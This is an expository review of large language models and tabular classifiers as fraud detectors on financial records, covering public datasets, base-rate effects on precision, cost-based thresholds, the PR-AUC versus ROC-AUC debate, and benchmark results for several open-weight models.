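# Large Language Models as Fraud and Anomaly Classifiers on Structured Financial Records: Base Rates, False Positives and Calibration

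## The task, the models and the measures

Fraud detection on structured financial records is the task of deciding, row by row, whether an entry in a table of payments or bookkeeping postings is fraudulent or otherwise needs a closer look. Banks and payment firms mostly use statistical classifiers for the first pass, which they train on past payments with known outcomes. In recent years, researchers have also tried large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can produce explanations in plain language and can classify records without first being trained on a bank's own data. Their answers are hard to evaluate because fraud is rare.

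### What a record holds

A record is one row of a table, and its fields are the columns. In *CardSim*, a Federal Reserve Board paper on simulating card payments, Allen (2025) gives each payment eight fields: the date and time, an identifier for the payer, an identifier for the payee, the amount, whether the card is credit or debit, whether the payment was remote or in person, the distance from the payer's home to the payee, and a fraud label. Real data are less tidy than this. *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Fraud Detection using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) reproduces the first row of IEEE-CIS, a public set of online card payments. That row has an amount of 68.5, product code W, a Discover credit card, the number 13926 in a field named card1, and no value in card2 and several other fields.

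Much of the evidence of fraud is not in the payment's own row. A $400 payment is hard to judge without knowing what the card usually spends, so analysts add fields computed from the card's history. NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud*, which describes the winning entry in a 2019 contest on the IEEE-CIS dataset, lists typical ones, such as the number of payments the cardholder made in the last 24 hours and how the average amount in that window compares with the usual daily average.

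A journal entry is the basic record of a transaction in a company's books. It debits one or more accounts and credits one or more others. Buying a laptop, for instance, debits equipment and credits the bank account. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the date, a posting ID that links the lines of one entry, the currency, the user who made the entry, tax rates, amounts, account codes and a free-text memo, which is the only field written in ordinary language.

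### Fraud, anomaly and suspicion

Fraud depends on intent, and no field records that intent when somebody uses a card without its owner's permission or books an invoice they know to be false. The bank finds out later, when a customer disputes the charge or an investigator reaches a conclusion. *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017) describes how the Spanish bank BBVA labelled its card transactions. An algorithm gave each transaction a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and legal staff then sorted the transactions into legal and illegal by hand, using both the score and customers' complaints. The labels that a later model has to reproduce therefore depend partly on an earlier detector's scores.

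Labels also miss some fraud, since a transaction is often labelled "legitimate" only because nobody complained. Allen points out that some frauds happen without the cardholder's knowledge, and that some victims, especially elderly people, choose not to report them.

An anomaly is a record unlike the others, whatever the cause. A cardholder's first payment in a foreign airport is anomalous but usually legitimate, while a thief's $12 online purchase may look like thousands of legitimate ones. A suspicion is a reason to investigate, and it can come from a rule, a model or a colleague's hunch. PaySim, a simulated set of mobile-money transactions, has separate columns for fraud and suspicion. According to Kaggle's *Synthetic Financial Datasets For Fraud Detection*, one column marks the transactions that the simulated criminals made, and the other marks any attempt to transfer more than 200,000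 in a single transaction.

What a classifier can learn to find depends on how its training records are labelled. Allen notes that without fraud labels, practitioners can do little except look for anomalies, and auditors are usually in that position. They run journal entry tests, which are fixed rules that flag suspicious entries for scrutiny. Kadir and colleagues had no fraud labels for their real ledger, so they treated the entries flagged by such rules as the correct answers. A good result on that ledger measures agreement with the rules rather than success at catching fraud.

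### Two kinds of model

A tabular model learns about fraud only from labelled rows. The simplest is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a record's fields, such as whether the amount is above $200 or whether the payer paid remotely. Training picks the questions that best separate fraudulent rows from legitimate ones. A new record's score is the share of frauds among the training rows that reached the end of the same branch. According to NVIDIA, a random forest builds many full trees in parallel, each on a random sample of rows and fields, and averages their predictions. XGBoost builds shallow trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and its final score is a weighted sum of their outputs. TabM is a recent neural network for the same task.

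These models use only the values in each field, so renaming "amount" to "V7" before training does not change the scores. The history matters a great deal, though. The contest winners added to each row the average amount for its card group, so that a tree could distinguish payments that were large for their group from those that were only large overall.

A language model's knowledge of fraud comes from learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, some of which is about stolen cards and false invoices. To use the model as a classifier, one writes the record out as text and prompts the model to assess it. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) does this by filling the blanks in a fixed sentence with values from the record or, where the field names are meaningless, by listing the names and values. The model then gives a score from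 1 (the lowest probability of fraud) to 5, with a brief explanation. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a flag.

In direct prompting, the model receives only the instruction and the record. A second method adds retrieved examples to the prompt. A search program finds past records that resemble the new one and includes them with their labels. The standard set-up of Tan and colleagues uses twenty such records. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights through additional training on labelled records. The model then classifies each new record without examples in the prompt.

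Tan and colleagues print the answers for one fraudulent payment from IEEE-CIS, a credit card charge of about $12 with a Gmail address and an empty address field. Under direct prompting, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, gave it a 2, and its explanation cited the low amount and the reputable email provider. With retrieved examples, the same model gave it a 4 and explained that most of the similar Gmail-and-credit-card cases in the prompt were frauds. That reasoning relies on a pattern in this one dataset, not on anything about Gmail in general. A single case cannot establish accuracy, and the researchers warn against reading such explanations as causal accounts.

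### Four public datasets

Privacy rules and commercial interest keep most payment data from being published. Allen describes the data that is published as "typically small, non-current, and masked". Four datasets recur in the work on language models, and Tan and colleagues use all of them.

| Dataset | One record is | Records | Fraud share | Origin | Field names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | a card payment | 284,807 | 0.17% | real, Europe, 2013 | masked, except time and amount |
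| CCFRAUD | a summary of a card client | 10,000,000 (a common copy has 1,048,575) | 5.98% | simulated | readable |
| IEEE-CIS | an online card payment | 590,540 | 3.5% | real, from the payment firm Vesta | partly masked |
| PaySim | a mobile-money transaction | 6,362,620 | 0.13% | simulated from real logs | readable |

CCF comes from a collaboration between the payment processor Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles. It covers two days in September 2013 and contains 492 frauds, according to its description on the dataset-sharing site OpenML (2020), though Tan and colleagues list 490. To keep the original data confidential, its publishers replaced 28 of the 30 fields with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original fields. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) shows a V1 of about −1.36 in the first row, and neither an analyst nor a language model can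 determine what that number represents.

Reports of CCFRAUD's size conflict. Tan and colleagues describe it as about 1 million transactions, but the class counts in their summary add up to exactly 10 million. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of language models on credit and fraud data, gives 1,048,575 rows. An Excel sheet can hold exactly that many rows below a header line, so the smaller version was probably cut off when someone opened the full file in a spreadsheet. The seven fields are the client's gender and state, the number of cards, the balance, the number of transactions, the number of international transactions and the credit limit. None of them describes an individual payment, although the literature usually calls the rows transactions.

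*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) describes IEEE-CIS as covering about six months of purchases made without a physical card. The amount, product code and email domain are easy to interpret, but several hundred other fields are not, including a block of counts named C1 to C14 whose exact meaning Vesta withheld. Allen explains that once someone reports fraud on an account, every later transaction on it is labelled fraudulent until the account closes or 120 days pass. A model that does well on this data may therefore be recognising compromised accounts as much as fraudulent payments.

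PaySim is simulated data based on one month of logs from a mobile-money service in an African country. Its simulated criminals take over accounts, transfer the money out and withdraw it as cash. The simulation cancels transactions that it detects as fraud, which leaves traces in the four account-balance columns. According to the Kaggle description, these columns "must not be used" for detection. Tan and colleagues kept them because very little would remain without them, and they advise giving more weight to the other three datasets.

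Of the four datasets, only the two simulated ones have readable feature names throughout. This matters because a language model's advantage over a tabular model, if it has one, should come from knowing what "billing address" or "credit limit" means. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful names might improve their results on the real data, but they could not check this.

### A running example and the measures

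In this example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of records that are truly fraudulent, is 0.1%, slightly below the rates in PaySim and CCF. Each flag costs $10 to review and each missed fraud costs $500. For simplicity, we assume that every review reaches the right answer and prevents the loss if the payment is fraudulent.

A model that flags nothing classifies 999,000 of these payments correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%, but it misses every fraud and costs the bank $500,000. This is why OpenML's description of CCF calls accuracy "not meaningful" for data this lopsided.

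Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate payments. Its confusion matrix is the table of its right and wrong decisions.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (true positives, TP) | 9,990 (false positives, FP) | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives, FN) | 989,010 (true negatives, TN) | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

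Six common measures follow from the four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of frauds flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False positive rate | share of legitimate records flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | share of flags that are frauds | TP / (TP + FP) | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 98.98% |
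| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.14 |
| MCC | correlation between flag and truth | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.24 |

This classifier is less accurate than flagging nothing, but it cuts the total cost from $500,000 to $207,900, which covers 10,790 reviews and 200 missed frauds. Its precision is low because the base rate of fraud is low, so the 1% of honest payments it wrongly flags far outnumber the 80% of frauds it catches.

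F1 ignores true negatives, so the many easy legitimate records cannot inflate it. But it has no fixed chance level. Flagging every record gives an F1 of 0.002 in the running example and 0.11 on CCFRAUD, where fraud is sixty times as common, so an F1 of 0.12 on CCFRAUD is close to worthless. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and does have a fixed chance level. It is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for chance and negative for decisions worse than chance. If a model flags nothing or everything, the formula divides by zero, and the result is usually set to 0 by convention.

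Published tables sometimes give precision as a macro average, the plain average of the precision for the fraudulent class and the precision for the legitimate class, which can be misleading. The classifier above has a macro-averaged precision of 54% because it is correct on 99.98% of the payments it does not flag, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. The precision figures that Kadir and colleagues give for their synthetic ledger match this kind of average, not the share of flags that were correct.

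All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold, the score at or above which a record is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but brings in more false positives. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate record, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The IEEE-CIS contest used ROC-AUC, and NVIDIA reports 0.936 for an XGBoost model from the winning team, tested on the last quarter of the labelled data. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. For a random ranking, the area under it, PR-AUC, is about equal to the base rate, which is 0.001 here.

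The two curves can make the same model look very different. At one threshold, the example classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which is not far from the ideal corner of the ROC plot, but its precision is 7.4%, near the bottom of the precision-recall plot. OpenML's description recommends PR-AUC for CCF. The areas under both curves depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would change neither. Calibration therefore needs a separate test, which checks, for example, whether about 2% of the payments scored 2% turn out to be fraudulent.

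## Base rates and the cost of errors

The low precision of the classifier in the running example follows from simple arithmetic, which also determines how accurate a detector must be before a bank can afford to use it.

### Precision and the base rate

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Among N payments, bN are fraudulent, and the model flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are legitimate, and the model flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the fraudulent share of all flags, so N cancels out:

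precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A slightly better classifier, with 90% recall and the same 1% false positive rate, would flag 900 of the 1,000 frauds in the running example and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Its precision would be 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%. On a test set of 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments, the same model would flag 900 frauds and 10 legitimate payments, and its precision would be 98.9%.

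This model flags fraudulent payments at 90 times the rate of legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90. In the balanced test set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 90 to 1. In the running example, they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. People who hear "90% recall, 1% false positives" tend to forget the starting odds, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied base-rate reasoning to software that detects network intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

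Better recall barely helps. If the model caught every fraud, its precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting false positives helps far more, and rearranging the formula gives the rate needed for a target precision p:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

If 1,000 in a million payments are fraudulent, a classifier with 90% recall catches 900 of them. For 50% precision, it can also flag only 900 of the 999,000 legitimate payments, a false positive rate of about 0.09%. For 90% precision, the rate must be about 0.01%. A test on 1,000 legitimate records would produce about one false positive at the 0.09% rate, which is too few to measure the rate.

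### How rare payment fraud is

Official statistics report fraud both by count, which is the share of payments that are fraudulent (b in the formula), and by value, which is the share of the money paid that is in fraudulent payments. The value rate equals the count rate multiplied by the ratio of the average fraudulent payment to the average payment, so the two rates can differ considerably.

The European figures below come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank. They cover the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024. The American figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. They cover 2023 and include only card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. The last column applies the precision formula to a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

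| Payments | Fraud rate by count | Fraud rate by value | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA cards, all | 0.015% | 0.033% | 1.3% |
| EEA cards, remote | 0.068% | 0.091% | 5.8% |
| EEA cards, in person | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.3% |
| EEA credit transfers | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| US debit and prepaid cards | 0.108% | 0.176% | 8.9% |
| US prepaid cards alone | 1.116% | 3.126% | 50% |

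The card fraud rate is higher by value than by number of payments because the average fraudulent card payment in the EEA was €76, while the average card payment was about €36. The rate for credit transfers is lower by value. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, but the average transfer was €5,370 because companies use transfers for large bills. Using a value rate in the precision formula therefore overstates precision for cards and understates it for transfers.

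British figures cannot be used in the formula. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, puts card fraud in 2025 at 0.057% of spending by value. It also counts 3.78 million cases, but a case is a defrauded card and may include several payments.

Published rates also leave out the fraud that banks stop. UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money. Card fraud losses came to £594.9 million in 2025, and banks prevented another £1.33 billion, so criminals attempted more than three times as much as they stole. A model that screens every attempt therefore has a higher base rate than the official one, while a model that screens only what existing filters let through may have a base rate close to the official one. If a model receives only the alerts from another detector, its base rate is that detector's precision. Given the 10,890 flags from the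 running example, a second model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would reach a precision of 89% if its errors were independent of the first model's. They probably would not be, since both models are likely to misclassify an unusual but legitimate payment.

The public datasets have much higher fraud rates than most of these payment streams. The rate in IEEE-CIS, 3.5%, is about 50 times that of remote card payments in the EEA, partly because of how the dataset labels compromised accounts. The detector in the table would have a precision of 85% on CCFRAUD, 77% on IEEE-CIS and 13% on CCF. Even CCF's fraud rate is about eleven times that of all EEA card payments.

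### When a flag pays for itself

A precision of 8.3% can be acceptable. In the running example, flagging a payment that has probability p of being fraudulent saves $500 × p on average, and reviewing it costs $10, so flagging is worthwhile when p is above 10 / 500, or 2%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general rule, which is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Write C(flag, legitimate) for the cost of flagging a legitimate payment, and so on for the other three outcomes. The threshold is then:

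t = [C(flag, legitimate) − C(pass, legitimate)] / [C(flag, legitimate) − C(pass, legitimate) + C(pass, fraud) − C(flag, fraud)]

With the example's costs this is (10 − 0) / (10 − 0 + 500 − 10), which is again 2%. The review cost applies to both correct and false flags because an investigator has to check every flagged payment. Elkan warned that people often assign incoherent costs by measuring them from different baselines. His example was a widely used credit dataset whose cost table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal because the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

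*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) applies the rule to individual payments. It sets the loss from a missed fraud equal to the amount paid, so the threshold is the review cost divided by the amount. If a review costs $10, a $50 payment is worth flagging when the chance of fraud is at least 20%, and a $5,000 payment when it is at least 0.2%. A payment under $10 is never worth reviewing. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, as Höppner and colleagues point out, and a bank cannot set a threshold for a model that answers only yes or no.

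The same costs determine whether a detector saves money overall. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the bank pays $108,900 for reviews and prevents $450,000 of fraud, a net saving of $341,100. If the false positive rate rises to 5%, the model makes 49,950 false flags and its precision drops to 1.8%. Reviews then cost $508,500 while the model still prevents $450,000 of fraud, so the bank is $58,500 worse off than if it flagged nothing. The bank breaks even at a false positive rate of about 4.4%, where precision is 2%.

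The 2% threshold has to apply to each payment's own probability of fraud, not to the average across flags. The 8.3% is an average over all 10,890 flags, and a few hundred near-certain frauds could keep it above 2% even if thousands of the other flagged payments each had only a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. Reviewing those payments would cost more than it saved.

Actual card fraud losses are much smaller than in the running example, where fraud costs an average of 50 cents across all payments. The Federal Reserve's figure for US debit and prepaid cards is 8.6 cents per payment, and the EBA's totals work out at about 1.2 euro cents per card payment. If each review costs $10, a US issuer that reviews more than 0.86% of its payments spends more on reviews than the entire fraud loss. At €10 a review, the European limit is about 0.12%. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would exceed both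 limits, so it would lose money on ordinary card payments unless reviews were much cheaper or it checked only riskier or larger payments.

This calculation probably understates the benefit of catching a fraud, because blocking a stolen card also prevents the thief's later purchases. But the card-issuing bank bears only part of the loss. In the Federal Reserve's data, merchants absorbed 49.9% of debit fraud losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders the rest. The average fraudulent payment was $78, so the issuer's share would be about $22. An issuer that counted only its own losses would therefore set its threshold at 45%, while a regulator that counted everyone's losses would set it at 13%.

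### Honest customers and full queues

A false alarm takes up an investigator's time, the only harm considered so far, but the bank may also decline the payment or freeze the account while it investigates. The fraud rates above don't count the honest payments that banks stopped, and the resulting harm is hard to measure. It includes lost sales, phone calls and customers who start using another card.

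Let c be the review cost, A the amount and d the extra cost of troubling an honest customer. The general rule then gives a threshold of (c + d) / (A + d). The table below uses two illustrative values of d, $20 for a declined payment and $100 for a frozen account. The last column is calculated from a card example by Elkan that has no review. In that example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud or lead to an arrest. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount.

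| Amount | Review only | Declined payment | Frozen account | Elkan's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20% | 43% | 73% | 23% |
| $500 | 2% | 5.8% | 18% | 5.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

In the first three cost columns, the threshold keeps falling towards zero as the amount grows. In Elkan's example, it never goes below about 2%, because the bank loses 2% of the amount whenever it refuses an honest customer. The right version depends on what the bank does after a flag. Slight suspicion is enough to flag a large payment if an employee will only take a quick look at it, but the bank needs stronger evidence to refuse the payment automatically.

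The total number of false positives also matters. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 9,990 honest customers. Adding a cost of $20 for each cuts the net saving from $341,100 to $141,300. At $100 each, the bank loses $657,900, even though the model's recall and precision have not changed.

Review teams also have limited time. In the Federal Reserve's survey, spending on fraud prevention, excluding transaction monitoring, averaged 2.8 cents per transaction. If all of it went to $10 reviews, it would pay for 2,800 reviews per million payments, enough to check about a quarter of the 10,890 flags in the running example. Those flags include 900 frauds, and the team would find about 231 of them by picking flags at random, or all 900 if the model ranked its flags perfectly.

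When there are more records in the queue than reviewers can check, the threshold is in effect the lowest score they reach, which may be well above the threshold that the costs suggest. The order of review should also depend on the amount. A $5,000 payment with a 1% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $50, so it should come before a $100 payment with a 20% chance, which has an expected loss of $20.

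Because fraud is rare, models are often trained on a balanced sample, with many of the legitimate records removed. Elkan argued that this has little effect on standard decision-tree and Bayesian classifiers, and recommended training on the data as they are, estimating a probability for each record and setting the threshold according to the costs of errors. A model trained on a balanced sample also gives scores that are too high for real use, so they need correcting before they are compared with a 2% threshold.

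### How the measures respond to the base rate

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within a single class, so changing the mix of fraudulent and legitimate records does not affect them, as long as the records within each class stay the same. ROC-AUC depends only on those two rates, so it does not change either. The other measures change with the mix. The table shows a model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate at four base rates.

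| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.27 |

As fraud becomes rarer, accuracy rises even though the flags become less reliable. F1 and MCC fall sharply, so the same model can have an F1 of 0.94 at a base rate of 50% and 0.15 at 0.1%. Comparing F1 or MCC across datasets with different fraud rates is therefore a poor way to tell which model is better.

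PR-AUC also depends on the base rate. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open-weight language models for probabilities on several financial tables. One of them, Gemma-2-9B, had a PR-AUC of 0.878 at predicting which loans would be repaid and 0.059 at predicting which companies would go bankrupt. But 80.3% of the loans were repaid and only 3.9% of the companies went bankrupt, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.803 on the first task and 0.039 on the second. The model's ROC-AUC was similar on both tasks, at 0.669 and 0.641.

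AlMarri and colleagues therefore divide PR-AUC by the base rate, which gives 1.09 for the loans and 1.51 for the bankruptcies. The ratio helps check whether a model beats chance, but it does not make the tasks comparable. Because PR-AUC cannot exceed 1, the ratio can reach at most 1.25 for the loans but about 26 for the bankruptcies.

### The dispute over PR-AUC

Many researchers studying rare events prefer PR-AUC to ROC-AUC, and they often cite Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). The paper argues that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of legitimate records that the model correctly passes. The example classifier's specificity of 99% sounds excellent, but a precision-recall plot makes its low precision obvious.

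McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader claim that PR-AUC is the better way to compare models whenever one class is rare. They show that the two areas are averages of similar quantities. Take each fraud in turn, set the threshold t at its score, and note the false positive rate f(t) and the share of all records flagged, q(t). Averaging over the frauds gives:

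ROC-AUC = 1 − average of f(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of f(t) / q(t)

When the threshold t is high, the model flags few records, so q(t) is small. Dividing by q(t) therefore gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. ROC-AUC weights all false positives equally.

In the running example, suppose a legitimate payment ranks first and a fraud second. Swapping them raises the precision at that fraud from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.0005 to PR-AUC when averaged over the 1,000 frauds. If instead the 900th fraud moves up from position 10,001 to 10,000, past one legitimate payment, PR-AUC rises by about 0.000000009, some 55,000 times less. ROC-AUC rises by the same tiny amount in both cases.

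Whether that weighting is desirable depends on how the bank will use the scores. If its team can review only the top 2,800 payments, only mistakes in the top few thousand matter, so PR-AUC is the more relevant measure. If missing a fraud is very expensive, as with $5,000 payments and a 0.2% threshold, the bank also needs to find frauds that the model ranks lower down, and PR-AUC gives them almost no weight. McDermott and colleagues likewise argue that PR-AUC suits cases where false positives are expensive relative to missed cases, whatever the base rate.

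Another objection to PR-AUC concerns fairness. When two groups have very different base rates, fixing the mistake that improves PR-AUC most tends to help the group with the higher rate. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by PR-AUC improved the ranking within the 5% group much more than within the 1% group. In a more realistic version, which shuffled scores at random and kept the best result, choosing by PR-AUC made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing by ROC-AUC improved both groups. Tests with XGBoost on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates and supported the prediction where the rates differed more.

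Payment data have this kind of gap. The fraud rate is 1.116% for US prepaid cards and 0.025% for debit payments over the networks that traditionally required a PIN. A bank that used PR-AUC to choose one model for both could improve detection on prepaid cards and worsen it on these debit payments without noticing. Reporting results separately for each type of payment would reveal this.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a ROC plot makes the burden of false alarms hard to see, and McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone does not justify choosing a model by PR-AUC. A bank cannot determine from the area under either curve how a model will perform at its chosen threshold. It needs the recall, false positive rate and precision at that threshold, calculated at the base rate it expects in use.

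### Phishing links at three base rates

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3-Beta, all now old models, at several base rates of phishing. The test used web addresses rather than financial records, so its error rates do not carry over to payments, but it shows how a falling base rate affects a model's flags. Each model received one address at a time. The prompt asked for a 0 if the address led to a phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal passwords or money, and a 1 if it was legitimate.

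The study used a balanced set of 10,000 addresses, two sets of 1,000 with 10% phishing and two sets of 1,000 with 1%. For the smaller sets it reports precision only as a macro average, but the underlying counts can be recovered from the accuracy and average recall. In the first 1% set, GPT-4o classified 91.7% of the addresses correctly, with an average recall of 0.859. Given 10 phishing addresses and 990 legitimate ones, these figures are only possible if it caught 8 of the 10 and raised 81 false alarms. Its precision for phishing was therefore 8/89, or 9%, while the reported average is 0.544.

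The table gives the recovered precision for phishing when the models received no examples. Where there are two figures, one is for each set.

| Model | 50% phishing | 10% phishing | 1% phishing | Reported average at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 51%, 60% | 9%, 12% | 0.544, 0.561 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87% | 45%, 51% | 7%, 9% | 0.535, 0.542 |
| Grok-3-Beta | 97% | 70%, 78% | 20%, 28% | 0.602, 0.640 |

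The models behaved much the same on all the sets. GPT-4o caught 83% of the phishing addresses in the balanced set, 82% in the first 10% set and 8 of 10 in the first 1% set, and it flagged between 8% and 9% of the legitimate addresses in each. Hasan and BusiReddyGari call the performance on the imbalanced sets robust, which is fair for recall and the false positive rate, but precision for phishing fell from 92% on the balanced set to 9% on the first 1% set.

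The recall figures at 1% are rough because each set has only ten phishing addresses. Catching nine of ten is compatible with a true recall from about 56% to nearly 100%. The false positive rates are more reliable because they rest on 990 addresses, and they drive the precision down. At a base rate of 0.1%, as in the running example, GPT-4o's rates from the first 1% set would give a precision of about 1%, and Grok-3-Beta's rates from its better set would give just under 4%.

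In the balanced results, each model's ROC-AUC equals its accuracy to four decimal places. This happens whenever a model answers only 0 or 1 on a balanced set. The ROC curve then has a single point between its two ends, so the area under it is the average of the two classes' recalls, which equals accuracy when the classes are balanced. The ROC-AUC therefore adds no information to the accuracy, and it doesn't show whether the models could have ranked the addresses well enough to let a user choose a stricter threshold.

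## Asking a language model directly

In the phishing test, each model saw only a web address and an instruction. Direct prompting works the same way for payments once a program has turned the table row into text. GPT-OSS-20B gave the fraudulent $12 credit card charge from IEEE-CIS a score of only 2. This example shows the steps and what can go wrong at each.

### From a row to a prompt

Tan and colleagues' prompt includes ten of the 393 fields in the IEEE-CIS data. They chose the ten by training a random forest on labelled payments and keeping the fields it relied on most, so even their direct prompts depend on past fraud labels. A bank without labels would have to use its own judgement or ask a language model to choose. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) found that statistical methods, which use the labels, generally selected fields that gave better predictions than those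 chosen by language models.

Including every field makes the prompt long. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. In *VRLLM*, a study from the card network Visa (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), writing out one payment with hundreds of fields took 600 to 1,300 tokens. Tan and colleagues' whole direct prompt, including the instruction, takes about 160 to 260. They argue that irrelevant fields also obscure the useful ones.

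The program then writes out the names and values, such as "TransactionAmt: 12.205" and "addr1: missing". The payment's time appears as 10372086, a count of seconds from an undisclosed starting date. A model would have to divide by 86,400 to find that this is 120 days and about an hour after the start, so converting such values before writing the prompt is safer.

Tokenization also makes numbers difficult for language models. Dou and colleagues, for example, rescale 3.125 to 3125, which the Llama 3 models receive as two tokens, 312 and 5. Split the same way, an amount of 1250 becomes 125 and 0, while an amount of 125 is a single token. A decision tree compares the two amounts as quantities, but a language model must have learned from text that one is ten times the other.

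Some values have no meaning that a model could have learned. The field card1 holds 2801, which looks like a quantity but is a masked code. The problem is worse in CCF, where the ten fields the random forest selected are all masked components with names like V10 and V14, so the prompt doesn't include the amount.

The order of the fields may matter too. Shuffling the columns of a table makes no real difference to a tree-based model, but a language model reads the fields as a sequence. AlMarri and colleagues warn that a different order or wording can change the answer, though they did not measure how often. Anyone building a classifier can check by giving the model the same few hundred records with the fields in several orders and counting how many flags change.

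The model is instructed to give a score and a brief explanation, using as few reasoning steps as possible. Models don't always comply. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, generated an average of 5,369 tokens per IEEE-CIS payment. The instruction also leaves out how rare fraud is and what a false alarm costs, so the model has no basis for deciding how much suspicion warrants a score of 4.

Finally, a program has to extract the score from the model's answer. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asks the model for a single line with a risk level from 1 to 5 and no explanation. The program takes the first match and lets the payment through if it finds none. The first match can be wrong when a model repeats the scale before answering, since "Score: 1 means the lowest probability" would count as a 1.

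Letting unreadable answers through is usually cheaper than reviewing them. If 1% of the answers in the running example were unreadable, 10,000 payments would pass unchecked. About ten would be fraudulent, at a cost of $5,000, while reviewing all 10,000 would cost $100,000. This comparison assumes that unreadable answers are no more common among frauds than among legitimate payments. A criminal who can put text into a field, such as a payment reference, might be able to cause them deliberately, which is a reason to monitor how many there are.

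### Six open-weight models on four datasets

Tan and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, on 8,000 records from each of the four public datasets. They kept each dataset's original fraud share and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the MCC, with recall in brackets.

| Model | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
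| Qwen3-14B | −0.01 (0%) | 0.09 (80%) | −0.01 (5%) | −0.05 (46%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.07 (85%) | 0.04 (99%) | 0.05 (77%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.00 (7%) | 0.09 (97%) | −0.03 (1%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.01 (43%) | 0.05 (99%) | −0.02 (5%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.04 (21%) | 0.04 (83%) | 0.00 (3%) | −0.03 (61%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.06 (64%) | 0.08 (77%) | −0.01 (8%) | 0.02 (100%) |
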